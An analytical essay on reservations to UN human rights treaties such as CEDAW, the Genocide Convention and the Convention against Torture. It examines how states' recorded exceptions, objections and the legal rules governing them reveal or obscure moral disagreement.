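# Reservations to Human Rights Treaties as a Record of Moral Disagreement

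## How a state records an exception to a human rights treaty

In human rights treaties, states promise to treat the people under their authority in certain ways, such as not torturing them and letting women vote on the same terms as men. A state that joins a treaty can usually file a reservation, a written statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of some of the treaty's provisions for that state. The United Nations publishes each reservation under the state's name, often with the state's reasons. Nearly every state has joined several of these treaties, and people often cite this as evidence of what humanity agrees on morally. The reservations may similarly be evidence of where states disagree.

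Some guidelines instruct AI assistants to give a plain verdict, not a survey of views, when fundamental human rights are at stake. Such a guideline is easier to defend the more genuine the agreement on those rights turns out to be.

The reservations that matter most for this question belong to six UN treaties.

- The United Nations' *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women* (CEDAW, 1979) obliges states to end discrimination against women in law, politics, work and the family. It had 189 parties in the UN's file of March 2026.
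- The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR, 1966) covers life, fair trial, speech, religion and other classic liberties, and has more than 170 parties.
- The Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) protects people under eighteen. Every UN member state except the United States has joined it.
- The Convention against Torture (1984) has more than 170 parties.
- The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (1965) has more than 180.
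- The Genocide Convention (1948), the oldest of the six, has more than 150.

According to *Reservations*, an explainer by the women's rights organisation IWRAW Asia Pacific, CEDAW is the most heavily reserved treaty in the UN human rights system.

### From signature to withdrawal

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about how treaties work, sets out the basic rules. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, adds detail in its *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011).

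A government usually begins by signing the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty's duties, but the state must refrain from acts that would defeat its "object and purpose", meaning its core aims, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States signed CEDAW on 17 July 1980 and Palau signed in 2011, but neither has ratified it. A state that signs without ratifying does not have to say which provisions it disagrees with.

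A state takes on a treaty's duties when it ratifies the treaty. A state that never signed can do this in one step, by accession. States make their reservations at this point, and a state that announced one when it signed must confirm it in writing when it ratifies. Afterwards it is generally too late to add one, because a late reservation fails if the treaty does not allow for it and even one other party objects.

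The reservation then goes to the depositary, which keeps the treaty's records. For these treaties, the depositary is the UN Secretary-General, who sends the reservation to the other parties and to the states that could still join. Under the International Law Commission's guidelines, the depositary checks whether the reservation is in due and proper form. If the reserving state disputes the result, the depositary refers the question to the other states. The depositary does not decide whether the reservation's content is acceptable.

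The other parties have twelve months to object. An objection is a formal written statement in which one party rejects another's reservation, and it too should include reasons where possible. The reserving state can withdraw its reservation in writing at any time, without anyone's consent. It can also narrow the reservation, but any attempt to widen it falls under the strict rule for late reservations.

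So the procedure makes reservations easy to withdraw and hard to add. A government that comes to accept a norm can withdraw its reservation the same week, but one that turns against a norm ten years after joining has almost no way to record the change through a reservation, short of leaving the treaty. A state's stock of reservations will therefore tend to shrink over time, regardless of how opinion there changes.

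### Why the label does not decide the effect

States also file understandings and declarations to explain how they interpret a provision or how they will apply it. These statements do not change a state's duties. But the Vienna Convention defines a statement that purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of a provision as a reservation, "however phrased or named", even if the government calls it an understanding or a declaration.

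Algeria's entry in the CEDAW file is a good example. When it acceded in 1996, its government "declares" that it is prepared to apply Article 2, the general duty to eliminate discrimination against women, on condition that the article does not conflict with the Algerian Family Code. Going by the verb, this is a declaration. But where the Family Code and Article 2 conflict, Algeria has undertaken to follow the Code, and so it has promised less than the article requires. An older United Nations table of CEDAW reservations accordingly lists the text as a reservation, and Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden all objected to it. The test works in the other direction as well: if a state files a "reservation" that merely explains how it reads an article, it has not reserved anything. (The IWRAW explainer tells readers that declarations have the same effect as reservations,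 which is true of Algeria's and false of genuine ones.)

For finding moral disagreement, it matters more whether a reservation is procedural or substantive. Procedural reservations concern how states settle disputes or submit to supervision. Algeria also refused to accept Article 29(1) of CEDAW, which lets one party to a dispute about the treaty take the other to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. Argentina's only reservation to CEDAW is to this same clause. That reservation is not evidence that Argentina's government valued women's equality less than its neighbours did. Substantive reservations concern what the treaty requires or forbids, and only these can contain recorded dissent, meaning a state's own written disagreement with a norm.

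Even a substantive reservation can be hard to interpret. Australia, which ratified CEDAW in 1983, advised that it was "not at present in a position" to introduce paid maternity leave throughout the country. On its face, this concerns means and timing. The Bahamas excluded Article 2(a), on writing equality into the constitution and laws, and Article 9(2), on the equal right of mothers and fathers to pass on their nationality, but its entry gives no reason. Algeria's reservation at least shows which law the government was protecting. The International Law Commission recommends that states give reasons "to the extent possible", which leaves them free to give none.

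### What the Vienna Convention bars, and what silence means

Article 19 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to file a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty permits only specified reservations that do not include it, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

The optional protocol to the ICCPR that abolishes the death penalty permits only one specified reservation. A state joining it may reserve the power to execute people in wartime for the most serious military crimes. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, noted in *CCPR General Comment No. 24* (1994) that the ICCPR itself has no clause on reservations. Reservations to it are therefore judged by whether they are compatible with its object and purpose. Article 28(2) of CEDAW explicitly bars reservations that are incompatible with that treaty's object and purpose.

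The bar on reservations incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose matters most in practice and is the vaguest of the three. The International Law Commission says a reservation fails this test if it affects an "essential element", one on which the general sense of the treaty depends, in a way that undermines the treaty's reason for existing. The word "essential" is still vague, but some of the Commission's more specific guidelines help. A state should word a reservation so that others can understand it and judge its compatibility. It may use a reservation to protect specific rules of its domestic law only if the treaty's essential elements are left intact. Reservations to dispute settlement provisions are normally acceptable.

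A general reservation meets these standards poorly because it puts a whole body of law above the treaty without naming the provisions affected. When Mauritania acceded to CEDAW in 2001, it approved those parts that were not contrary to Islamic Sharia and were in accordance with its constitution. Neither a Mauritanian woman nor another government could tell from this wording which articles Mauritania had accepted.

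Under Article 20(5) of the Vienna Convention, a state counts as having accepted a reservation if it raises no objection within twelve months of being notified of it, or by the date it joins the treaty, if that is later. The United Nations table lists eleven governments that objected to Mauritania's reservation, all of them European. The other parties, the great majority, did not object and so accepted by default a reservation that few of them can have examined closely.

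An objection to a reservation can have the same legal effect as silence. Suppose that state A joins CEDAW but excludes Article 9(2), on the nationality of children. State B accepts the reservation by not objecting within a year, so Article 9(2) does not apply between A and B. State C objects, but does not oppose the treaty's entry into force between itself and A. Under Article 21(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the provision to which the reservation relates does not apply between A and C "to the extent of the reservation". Because A excluded all of Article 9(2), none of it applies between A and C, which leaves C in the same position as B. Their positions would differ only if A had modified the provision instead of excluding it, because the modified version would apply to B but not to C.

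C can go further and state definitely that the treaty will not enter into force between itself and A. In a trade agreement this would hurt A, which would lose C's concessions, but in a human rights treaty it would free A from every promise it had made to C and do nothing for the women in A.

The same mismatch appears in Article 21(1), under which a reservation changes the provision for both sides. If state A exempts its steel industry from a tariff cut, state B need not cut its own steel tariff for A. But if A's reservation lets it deny nationality rights to mothers in A, it would be absurd for B to gain the right to deny them to mothers in B. The International Law Commission rules this out by providing that, where an obligation is not by its nature reciprocal, the other parties' duties stay the same.

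An objection to a human rights reservation is worth more as evidence of moral disagreement than as a legal instrument. The objecting government has said publicly, usually about a friendly state, that a particular exception goes too far. Silence is much weaker evidence, because it may mean approval, tact, or only that nobody in the foreign ministry reviewed the reservation.

### Who decides that a reservation is impermissible

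States file reservations that look incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, and the Vienna Convention does not designate a judge to rule on them. It also has no article that plainly settles whether a state with an impermissible reservation is bound by all of the treaty, part of it or none of it.

The Human Rights Committee, the expert treaty body that reviews how the parties carry out the ICCPR, tried to close the gap in November 1994. At the time, 46 of the 127 parties had entered 150 reservations between them, and the Committee wanted to know which duties it was supposed to monitor. The ordinary rules rely on states to object to each other's reservations, which makes sense when they have exchanged promises and each stands to lose by the other's exception. The Committee argued that the ICCPR is different because it gives rights to individuals rather than creating a web of exchanges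 between states. A government that loses nothing by another state's reservation often sees no legal interest in objecting, so the absence of objections cannot show that the reservation is compatible with the Covenant. The Committee concluded that the task of judging compatibility "necessarily falls" to itself, since it cannot examine a state's report or an individual's complaint without first taking a view on which duties the state has.

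The Human Rights Committee then said that an unacceptable reservation will "generally be severable". Under severance, the reservation has no effect and the state remains bound by the entire Covenant, including the provision it had tried to avoid. This result is attractive if one thinks of the Covenant as belonging to the people it protects, since they should not lose a right because their government attached an unlawful condition to it.

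Three governments influential in the UN rejected the conclusion within a year. The United States' *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)* (1995) conceded that overly broad reservations were a proper concern but called the comment's approach much too sweeping. The United Kingdom's *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)*, sent in July 1995, are the most patiently argued of the three and probably the most damaging. France's *Observations of States parties under article 40, paragraph 5, of the Covenant* (1995) rejected the Committee's whole analysis of who decides whether a reservation is valid and what follows if it is not.

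The United States, France and the United Kingdom have a strong case on the Committee's powers. As the United States pointed out, the drafters of the Covenant could have authorised the Committee to give binding interpretations and chose not to. France argued more bluntly that a treaty body owes its existence to the treaty and has only the powers the parties gave it, so the parties alone decide on reservations. The United Kingdom accepted that the Committee must be able to take a view of a reservation in order to do its job, but disputed the word "determine". It argued that a ruling that settles the matter has to bind every party, and that no party had agreed in advance to such a ruling, or to one reached without a judicial process. This seems right, because the Committee had shown that it needs a working opinion, which falls some way short of a binding ruling.

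The argument about the nature of human rights is more evenly balanced. The United Kingdom observed that the modern law of reservations grew out of the International Court of Justice's 1951 advisory opinion on the Genocide Convention, which is itself a treaty for the benefit of individuals. The judges had said explicitly that the parties to it had no interests of their own, only a common one. This is a good answer to the claim that the rules do not belong in this field, but it does not address the Committee's observation about how they work in practice. France called it unjustified to assume that states would fail to use their right to object with proper care. Mauritania's later reservation drew only eleven objections from a far larger number of parties, which suggests that the Committee was closer to the truth on this point.

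The disagreement is deepest over severance, which the three governments opposed by arguing from consent. The United States said that "obligation is based on consent", and that a state that has expressly refused a provision cannot be bound to it by a legal fiction. It described its own reservations to the ICCPR as integral parts of its consent and warned that if any of them proved ineffective, its whole ratification could be invalid. France argued that a reservation is a condition the state attaches to its consent, so if the condition is unlawful, the consent is invalid and the state is not a party. The United Kingdom also held that a state whose reservation is fundamentally incompatible with the treaty has not become a party unless it withdraws the reservation. It accepted that severance might be possible in suitable cases, but only if the provision were removed along with the reservation,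 so that the state would still not be bound by that provision.

Governments have not always acted on this view. In 1988 France objected to a declaration that East Germany had attached to the Convention against Torture, because it was contrary to the treaty's object and purpose. By the reasoning in France's 1995 letter, East Germany should then not have been a party at all. Yet France said its objection did not prevent the convention from entering into force between the two countries. East Germany withdrew the statement in 1990, by which time it was calling it a reservation. The Committee understandably found it unsatisfactory for a state to object and then carry on as before, since this leaves the question of consent unanswered.

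The Committee had complained that reservations often show a reluctance to change a particular law. The United States replied that a large majority of all reservations are made to conform to existing law, and that a state which takes its duties seriously may well file more of them, because it has checked its statutes against the treaty. If so, a careful government may have more reservations on file than one that never intended to comply. The law that a reservation protects may itself express a moral position, as a family code does, or it may be only an administrative arrangement that nobody has got round to changing. One therefore has to look at the law in question to judge what the reservation reveals about moral belief.

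Severance may also discourage states from joining treaties. The United Kingdom feared that under the Committee's rule governments could no longer assure their parliaments that a reservation would hold, and would stay out of human rights treaties or leave them. France argued that some treaties would never have gathered enough members without the states that reservations brought in. These are predictions by interested parties, and neither government offered figures. But if they are even partly right, severance also makes the record of disagreement less complete. A state that stays out because it cannot rely on its reservation still rejects the norm, but leaves no text stating its dissent or the reason for it.

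In its 2011 Guide, the International Law Commission accepted part of each side's position in this dispute. The parties to a treaty, courts with jurisdiction over a dispute, and treaty bodies may all assess whether a reservation is permissible, each within its own competence. A court's assessment binds the parties to the case if the court's decisions do. A treaty body's assessment has no more legal force than the document in which it appears, though the reserving state must consider it. The Commission also decided that acceptance by another state cannot make an impermissible reservation permissible. An earlier draft would have made such a reservation permissible if the depositary expressly drew the parties' attention to it and none of them objected, but the Commission left that guideline out of the final text.

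The Commission settled for a presumption of severance. An invalid reservation is void, and the state that made it remains a party without its benefit, as the Human Rights Committee had wanted, unless the state has expressed a contrary intention or that intention is otherwise clear. The state may also announce at any time that it refuses to remain a party on those terms, which preserves the principle of consent. If a treaty body has found the reservation invalid and the state does not want to be a party without it, the state should say so within twelve months of the finding.

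## Reservations to the bans on genocide, slavery and torture

The rule that a reservation must be compatible with a treaty's object and purpose came out of a dispute over the Genocide Convention. The Convention defines genocide as certain acts, such as killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part, and its parties promise to prevent and punish those acts. Article IX lets either side in a dispute about the Convention take the case to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for cases between states. This includes disputes over whether a state has committed genocide.

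The Soviet Union, Ukraine and Belarus rejected Article IX when they signed in December 1949, and Bulgaria, Poland and Romania did the same when they joined in 1950. They held that a case should go to the Court only if every state involved agreed. Ecuador objected to the Soviet reservations in March 1950, and Australia followed on 15 November. Under the practice the UN had inherited from the League of Nations, a state could join with a reservation only if all existing parties accepted it, so a single objection might have kept the Soviet bloc out. On 16 November the General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion.

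### The 1951 opinion

The General Assembly mainly wanted to know whether a state can count as a party to the Genocide Convention while it maintains a reservation that some parties reject and others accept. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion on Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), adopted by seven votes to five, answered that it can if the reservation is compatible with the Convention's object and purpose. Each party was to apply this test itself, and one that found the reservation incompatible could treat the reserving state as a non-party while others treated it as a party.

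The majority argued that the General Assembly had wanted as many states as possible to join, and that excluding a state over a minor reservation would weaken the authority of the moral principles behind the Convention. But it also argued that the Assembly could not have meant to sacrifice the Convention's purpose to gain members. The compatibility test was meant to respect both aims. The majority further held that the principles underlying the Convention bind states even without a treaty, so no state could free itself to commit genocide by staying out or by filing a reservation.

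Judges Guerrero, McNair, Read and Hsu Mo defended the unanimity rule in a joint dissent. They regarded it as the established law, and they thought that in a humanitarian treaty it matters more for all parties to carry the same obligations than for many states to join. They also doubted that the new test could work. Everyone agrees that the Convention aims to suppress genocide, but does its purpose extend to the articles on enforcement? If governments answer that differently, nobody can say for certain who is a party. (Judge Álvarez, who dissented separately, thought that treaties of this kind should not admit reservations at all.)

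The dissenters had identified the weakness in the majority's test, because the majority never said whether a reservation to Article IX passes it. The Netherlands has held since 1966 that such a reservation fails, and therefore does not consider the United States, Malaysia or Singapore parties to the Genocide Convention. The United Kingdom has said for decades that it cannot accept these reservations, though most other governments have said nothing about them.

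### What the standing reservations concern

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide*, a page in the Dutch government's register of treaties, listed statements by 35 states in July 2025. Of these states, 28 made statements that limit or comment on the Convention's provisions. Among the other seven, Canada, Israel and Palestine argued about whether Palestine is a state, Cyprus and Greece rejected other states' reservations, Australia listed territories, and Rwanda withdrew a reservation. The treaty had 154 parties by June 2026, according to a later copy of the database, and Djibouti, the newest, joined without a reservation.

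| Subject of the statement | Article | States |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction of the ICJ | IX | 17 |
| Which criminal courts may try genocide | VI | 6 (Algeria, Morocco, Myanmar, Philippines, United States, Venezuela) |
| Appeals to UN organs to act | VIII | 1 (Myanmar) |
| Colonies and disputed territories | XII | 12 |
| Extradition | VII | 5 (Malaysia, Philippines, Portugal, United States, Venezuela) |
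| Which states may join | XI | 1 (Vietnam) |
| Immunity of office-holders | IV | 1 (Philippines) |
| Definition of genocide | II | 1 (United States) |
| Priority of the national constitution | None named | 1 (United States) |

Several states appear in more than one row. Eighteen states have a procedural reservation or statement in the rows on Articles VI, VIII and IX. Argentina's reservation to Article IX is the narrowest of these because it covers only disputes about territories that Argentina claims.

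Seventeen states have a substantive reservation to the Genocide Convention, but most of these reservations express no doubt about the ban. Eleven states, nearly all from the former Soviet bloc, wanted the ban to apply more widely and object that Article XII lets colonial powers choose whether to extend the Convention to their colonies. Argentina's statement on Article XII protects its claim to the Falkland Islands. The five reservations on extradition mostly keep national rules about handing over suspects. Venezuela, for instance, does not extradite its own citizens.

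The Philippine reservation to Article IV comes closest to an exception. That article requires states to punish people who commit genocide, including rulers and public officials. In 1950 the Philippines declared that it did not read the article as overriding the immunities its constitution gives to certain officials. A Philippine president could escape trial, at least while in office, for an act that the Philippines agrees is a crime.

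A state can contest a norm itself by claiming that the forbidden act is sometimes permissible. It can also accept the norm but dispute its definition (which acts the ban covers) or its enforcement (who may judge and punish). Parties to the Genocide Convention have made many reservations about enforcement and a few statements about definition, but none has claimed in a reservation that genocide is permissible.

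The rules on reservations only partly explain why states so rarely reserve against the bans themselves. A reservation that permitted genocide would fail the object-and-purpose test, and few governments would want to make one. But the same test applies to CEDAW, and Algeria still entered a reservation to the general duty to end discrimination against women. About forty UN members, including Japan and Indonesia, have never joined the Genocide Convention, so they have no reservations to examine.

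### How the United States narrowed the definition

The United States joined the Genocide Convention in 1988 with several understandings, two of which narrow the definition of genocide in Article II. The article requires intent to destroy a group "in whole or in part", which the United States reads as a specific intent to destroy it in whole or in *substantial* part. The article also lists causing "serious bodily or mental harm" to members of the group as an act of genocide. The United States takes mental harm to mean "permanent impairment of mental faculties through drugs, torture or similar techniques".

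Suppose a militia sets out to destroy a minority and terrorises its villages for months, leaving the survivors with severe trauma from which most recover after several years. This could be serious mental harm under the Convention, but not on the American reading, which requires permanent impairment. The militia's other acts might still be genocide. The United States has defined one crime more narrowly, without claiming that terrorising a minority is acceptable.

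International courts later agreed with one of these readings but not the other. In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the ICJ also required intent to destroy a substantial part of the group. But the UN tribunal for Rwanda held in *Akayesu* in 1998 that serious mental harm need not be permanent.

Thirteen governments responded to the American ratification of the Genocide Convention. Most addressed a reservation under which nothing in the Convention requires or authorises action that the US Constitution prohibits, as the United States interprets it. None objected to the understandings on intent and mental harm, so the objections are not a reliable guide to where governments disagree about the definition of genocide.

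### Who may judge a state accused of genocide

The American reservation to Article IX, which requires the United States' consent before any case against it can go ahead, had little to do with genocide. According to the Congressional Research Service (1985), the research arm of the US Congress, Richard Lugar, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, made the reservation his condition for supporting ratification. The administration accepted it because it saw it as the only way to win over the Senate and because Nicaragua had recently sued the United States in the ICJ over the mining of its harbours.

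A reservation like this can decide a case. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda over the conduct of Rwandan forces on its territory, relying on the Genocide Convention among other treaties. Rwanda had excluded Article IX when it joined in 1975. The Congo argued that this reservation was void because no state may opt out of the ban on genocide. In 2006 the Court held, by fifteen votes to two, that it had no jurisdiction. It accepted that the ban binds every state without exception, but said that this does not give a court the power to hear a case. Rwanda's reservation excluded one method of settling disputes and did not change its duties regarding genocide. The Court also noted that the Congo had never objected to the reservation.

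Five of the judges wrote in a joint separate opinion that the Court should revisit the question, because it was not self-evident that a reservation to Article IX is always compatible with the Convention's purpose. Their doubt has some force. *From Rwanda to Sudan* (Orakhelashvili, 2025) quotes the lawyer Yonah Diamond, who describes the ICJ as the only institution in the world with authority to examine whether states comply with the Convention. If he is right, a state that excludes Article IX still has all its duties, but no court can find that it has broken them. In March 2025 Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates before the ICJ of complicity in genocide in Darfur. The Emirates had excluded Article IX in 2005, and in May 2025 the Court removed the case from its list without examining the accusation. Myanmar never excluded Article IX, so The Gambia could sue it in 2019.

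A reservation to Article IX is weak evidence of what a government thinks about genocide. Rwanda, where extremists murdered hundreds of thousands of Tutsi in 1994, kept its reservation until December 2008.

The lack of a reservation is no better as evidence of conduct. Cambodia joined the Genocide Convention in 1950 without reservations, and the Khmer Rouge later killed well over a million people there. Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979, but their government, Democratic Kampuchea, still held Cambodia's seat at the UN when Vietnam joined the convention in 1981. It objected, calling the move a "cynical, macabre charade" and accusing Vietnamese troops of massacring more than 2.5 million Cambodians, so even the Khmer Rouge evidently found the norm worth invoking.

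### Slavery

Article 8 of the ICCPR bans slavery and the slave trade in its first paragraph, servitude in its second and forced labour in its third. The Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *Reservations and declarations made by State parties* (2017), which is organised by article, has one entry for Article 8, from Samoa, and it concerns only forced labour. Samoa interprets the term in line with its constitution, which does not treat work required by Samoan custom as forced labour. This is a fairly small dispute about definition. No state had reserved the bans on slavery or servitude by name.

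The same list has 28 states with reservations or declarations on Article 14, on fair trials, and 17 on Article 10, largely about separating different kinds of prisoner. So governments were quite willing to reserve parts of the ICCPR, and the blank against slavery is probably more than a habit of not bothering. (The list does leave out general reservations that name no article.)

The absence of a reservation can mean little in practice. Mauritania joined the ICCPR in 2004 with reservations on religion and on equality in marriage, but none on slavery. It did not make owning a slave a crime until 2007. If Mauritanian slaveholders, or officials who tolerated them, rejected the ban on slavery, their dissent does not appear in the country's reservations.

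### Torture

Article 1 of the Convention against Torture defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe physical or mental pain for a purpose such as punishment or extracting a confession, with the involvement or consent of a public official. The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* file listed 173 parties before Tuvalu, Dominica and Saint Lucia joined between 2024 and 2026.

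The torture convention lets states opt out of two procedures. Under Article 20, its expert committee can open an inquiry if it receives well-founded indications of systematic torture, but a state may refuse this when it joins. A state may also refuse Article 30(1), which allows disputes to go to the International Court of Justice. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Dominica and Saint Lucia refused both procedures, Tuvalu refused only the second, and none of the three made any other reservation. China has also refused both procedures.

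France refused the ICJ clause in 1986, but in 1988 it accepted that individuals could bring complaints against it to the committee. The Dutch register lists these acceptances, from France, Belgium, Canada and many others, under the heading "reservation", although they submit the state to more supervision. Counting the headings would therefore misclassify some of the Convention's more willing parties as dissenters.

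Refusing inquiries deserves more suspicion than refusing the ICJ clause, because the committee can act without another government suing. In 2011 the United States objected to Pakistan's reservations to six articles, complaining that Pakistan had made its duties unclear and had also refused the inquiries that might have shown whether it was meeting them.

A few states have entered reservations to the treaty's definition of torture, which is in Article 1. Fiji declared in 2016 that it did not recognise the definition and would follow its own constitution instead. Thirteen governments objected, and Fiji withdrew that reservation in 2020. Botswana still has a reservation accepting Article 1 only as far as "torture" means what Section 7 of its constitution prohibits. Section 7 exempts any punishment that was lawful before independence, including whipping. Botswana thus agrees that torture is wrong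 but does not accept the treaty's definition as the test of whether its traditional punishments are torture.

The United States similarly limited Article 16, which obliges parties to prevent "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment" that falls short of torture. *Reservations and Declarations*, a compilation of the American statements, records that the United States accepted this obligation only insofar as the phrase means treatment that the Fifth, Eighth and Fourteenth Amendments to its Constitution prohibit. It had used the same formula for Article 7 of the ICCPR. Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden objected. In 2005 Alberto Gonzales, then the nominee for attorney general, told senators that Article 16 did not protect foreigners whom the United States held abroad, because those amendments did not protect them either. Congress extended the protection to them by statute at the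 end of that year.

The American understanding of mental pain concerned the definition of torture. Article 1 requires severe mental pain or suffering. The United States requires "prolonged mental harm" resulting only from listed causes, such as a threat of imminent death or the use of mind-altering substances. The Netherlands said this appeared to restrict the definition, but considered that it had no effect on American obligations.

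The wording did affect American conduct. Congress had put it into the criminal law against torture, and in August 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning, would not break that law. They accepted that it amounted to a threat of imminent death, but expected it to cause no prolonged mental harm. The CIA then waterboarded three prisoners. President George W. Bush maintained in public that the United States did not torture, and he could say so because his lawyers had already concluded that waterboarding fell outside the legal definition.

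## Reservations to CEDAW for crowns, custom, communal law and abortion

India, Israel, Malta and the United Kingdom have all made exceptions to CEDAW that do not rest on Islamic law, the best-known ground for reservations. Many of these exceptions concern Article 2, on the general duty to end discrimination, or Article 16, on equality in marriage and the family.

A state that makes an exception may be doing one of four things. It may be rejecting the norm because it believes the unequal treatment is right. It may be limiting the norm's reach, accepting it in general but exempting an institution or group. It may be deferring the norm, accepting it as an aim but saying that it lacks the time or money to comply. Or it may be guarding against an interpretation, refusing a duty that the treaty does not state but that someone might later read into it. One way to tell these apart is to ask what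 would lead the state to withdraw the exception. A state that rejects the norm would have to change its mind, while one that defers for lack of money may only need a larger budget.

### Family law left to religious communities

When India ratified CEDAW in 1993, it promised equality in marriage subject to its policy of "non-interference in the personal affairs of any Community" unless the community itself seeks and agrees to the change. Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Parsis in India marry and divorce under separate laws, so each community can in effect decide how much equality the promise requires.

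Israel's reservation to Article 16 applies wherever its religious communities' personal-status laws do not conform to it. Israel also exempts the appointment of women as judges of religious courts where a community's law forbids it. Singapore reserves all but one paragraph of Article 2, and parts of Article 16, where compliance would conflict with the religious or personal laws of its minorities. In practice this mainly concerns Muslims, who are about 15% of the population. A Muslim man can take a second wife with official permission, while polygamy is a crime for nearly everyone else. *Reservations to CEDAW* (Freeman 2009), a study for UNICEF, traces several such reservations to general policies of leaving personal status to ethnic and religious communities.

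The argument for such policies is that a legislature controlled by the majority may impose the majority's customs in the name of equality when it rewrites a minority's marriage law. A minority that feels attacked may also unite behind its clergy. The ICCPR also protects minorities' right to practise their religion and enjoy their culture. On this view, a community should reform its own family law, and members who dislike that law should be free to leave, a freedom the political theorist Chandran Kukathas particularly emphasizes.

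The philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied that group rights often strengthen the men who already run the group, because cultural rules so often concern marriage and the home. A woman in the minority then has fewer rights against her husband than a neighbour outside it has, though both are citizens of the same state. She may also lose her family if she leaves the group.

India's history supports both sides. In 1985 its Supreme Court awarded maintenance to Shah Bano, a divorced Muslim woman. Muslim organisations protested, and in 1986 Parliament passed a law to restrict such claims. In 2017, in a case brought by Muslim women, the Court struck down the practice by which a Muslim husband could divorce his wife instantly by saying so three times. But when a Hindu nationalist government made the practice a crime in 2019, many Muslims saw this as an attack on their community. The reply to the autonomy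 argument is still stronger here, because India's declaration requires the community's consent without giving the women in it a separate say. But it does not follow that a hostile majority should make the change by criminal law.

The autonomy argument does not fit Israel well, because religious law there also binds the majority. Rabbinical courts have sole authority over divorce between Jews, and a Jewish woman needs her husband to grant the divorce. Israel appointed its first woman judge to a Sharia court in 2017, but the rabbinical courts remain closed to women judges.

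India, Israel and Singapore all limit the reach of Article 16, but none of them argues in its text that wives should have fewer rights. Any dissent comes from the communities or the people who speak for them. India also made a different kind of exception, a deferral, for Article 16(2), which requires states to register all marriages. It supports registration "in principle" but calls it impractical in a vast country with varied customs, religions and levels of literacy.

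### Thrones, titles and chieftaincies

The United Kingdom ratified CEDAW in 1986 on the understanding that its duties under the treaty do not extend to the throne, the peerage, titles of honour or coats of arms. It also exempted the affairs of religious denominations and anything done to keep the armed forces effective in combat. Spain and Monaco exempt the succession to their thrones. Liechtenstein reserves the right to apply Article 3 of its constitution, which leaves the succession to the princely family's own rules. Lesotho excludes Article 2 of CEDAW where it conflicts with the law on succession to the throne or to chieftaincies.

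Of these five states, only the United Kingdom has since given daughters an equal claim to the throne. Under a 2013 act, in force since 2015, the eldest child comes first regardless of sex, for anyone born after 28 October 2011. The United Nations file of March 2026 still lists the exemption. It continues to cover the peerage, where most hereditary titles pass only to men. The clause on combat also remains, although Britain opened every combat role to women in 2018.

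Spain gave daughters an equal claim to noble titles in 2006, but not to the crown, and Felipe VI became king in 2014 ahead of two older sisters. In Monaco, Prince Jacques is the heir, although his twin sister Gabriella was born two minutes before him. Liechtenstein excludes women from the throne altogether. In Lesotho, courts in 2013 and 2014 rejected Senate Masupha's claim to succeed her father as a principal chief. An older United Nations list, *Declarations, Reservations and Objections to CEDAW*, includes a reservation by Luxembourg that cites a family compact of 1783. Luxembourg has since withdrawn it, and since 2011 its law has let the eldest child inherit the throne.

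All of these states limit where the norm applies, but they usually exempt only a tiny area. Freeman counts the descent of royal and customary titles among "relatively technical matters". This is fair for the Spanish crown, but less so for Lesotho, where principal chiefs sit in the upper house of parliament. Even so, a rule that puts a younger son before an older daughter is the kind of discrimination that CEDAW forbids. The United Kingdom's exception for the throne now covers a rule that the country has abandoned for new generations.

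Japan's Imperial House Law allows only men to inherit the throne, yet Japan joined CEDAW without a reservation. In October 2024 the CEDAW Committee, the convention's treaty body, recommended that Japan change the law. Japan protested, and in January 2025 it announced that it had asked the UN not to spend Japan's voluntary contributions on the Committee. Because no reservation records this dissent, comparing only reservations would suggest that Spain objects more than Japan to a woman on the throne.

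### Customs that only time can change

Niger joined CEDAW in 1999 with reservations to the duties to abolish discriminatory customs, particularly on inheritance, and to change social patterns of conduct. Other reservations cover equal rights during marriage and at divorce, the right to decide on the number and spacing of children, and the choice of a family name. Niger accepts a woman's right to choose where she lives only if she is unmarried. It says these provisions cannot apply immediately because customs "can be modified only with the passage of time and the evolution of society".

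Niger's explanation is a deferral. Freeman suggests that many reserving states are not yet fully committed to the convention's norms but "want to remain in the conversation", and Niger's wording fits that description. However, Niger sets no date and names no steps. A government that waits for society to evolve can wait indefinitely, and Article 2(f) requires it to act on discriminatory customs. The restriction to unmarried women is harder to read as a deferral, because it defines who has the right and so amounts to a refusal for married women.

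Nearly everyone in Niger is Muslim, but the government cites custom and never mentions Islamic law. Grouping reservations by stated reason therefore does not always group them by underlying belief. Malawi, which is mostly Christian, gave a similar reason in 1987, when it declined, for the time being, to eradicate deep-rooted traditional customs immediately. It has since withdrawn that reservation.

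Micronesia's exception for custom, from 2004, is narrower. It covers the succession to certain traditional titles, and marital customs that divide tasks or decisions "in purely voluntary or consensual private conduct". The condition of consent gives this limit a plausible rationale. If a couple agree that she will look after the money and he the garden, the state has little reason to interfere. But Article 5 is directed at the expectations people grow up with. A woman raised to leave decisions to her husband may consent to exactly the custom that the article asks states to change, so her consent does not show that the custom is harmless. Still, unlike Niger's wording, Micronesia's does not protect a custom that a wife resists.

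### Abortion and the wording of Article 16

Article 16(1)(e) gives women and men the same rights to decide freely on the number and spacing of their children, and to have the information and means to do so. It does not mention abortion. Malta, which joined in 1991, does not consider itself bound by this provision to the extent that it could be read as requiring Malta to legalise abortion. Monaco made the same exception in 2005 and extended it to sterilisation.

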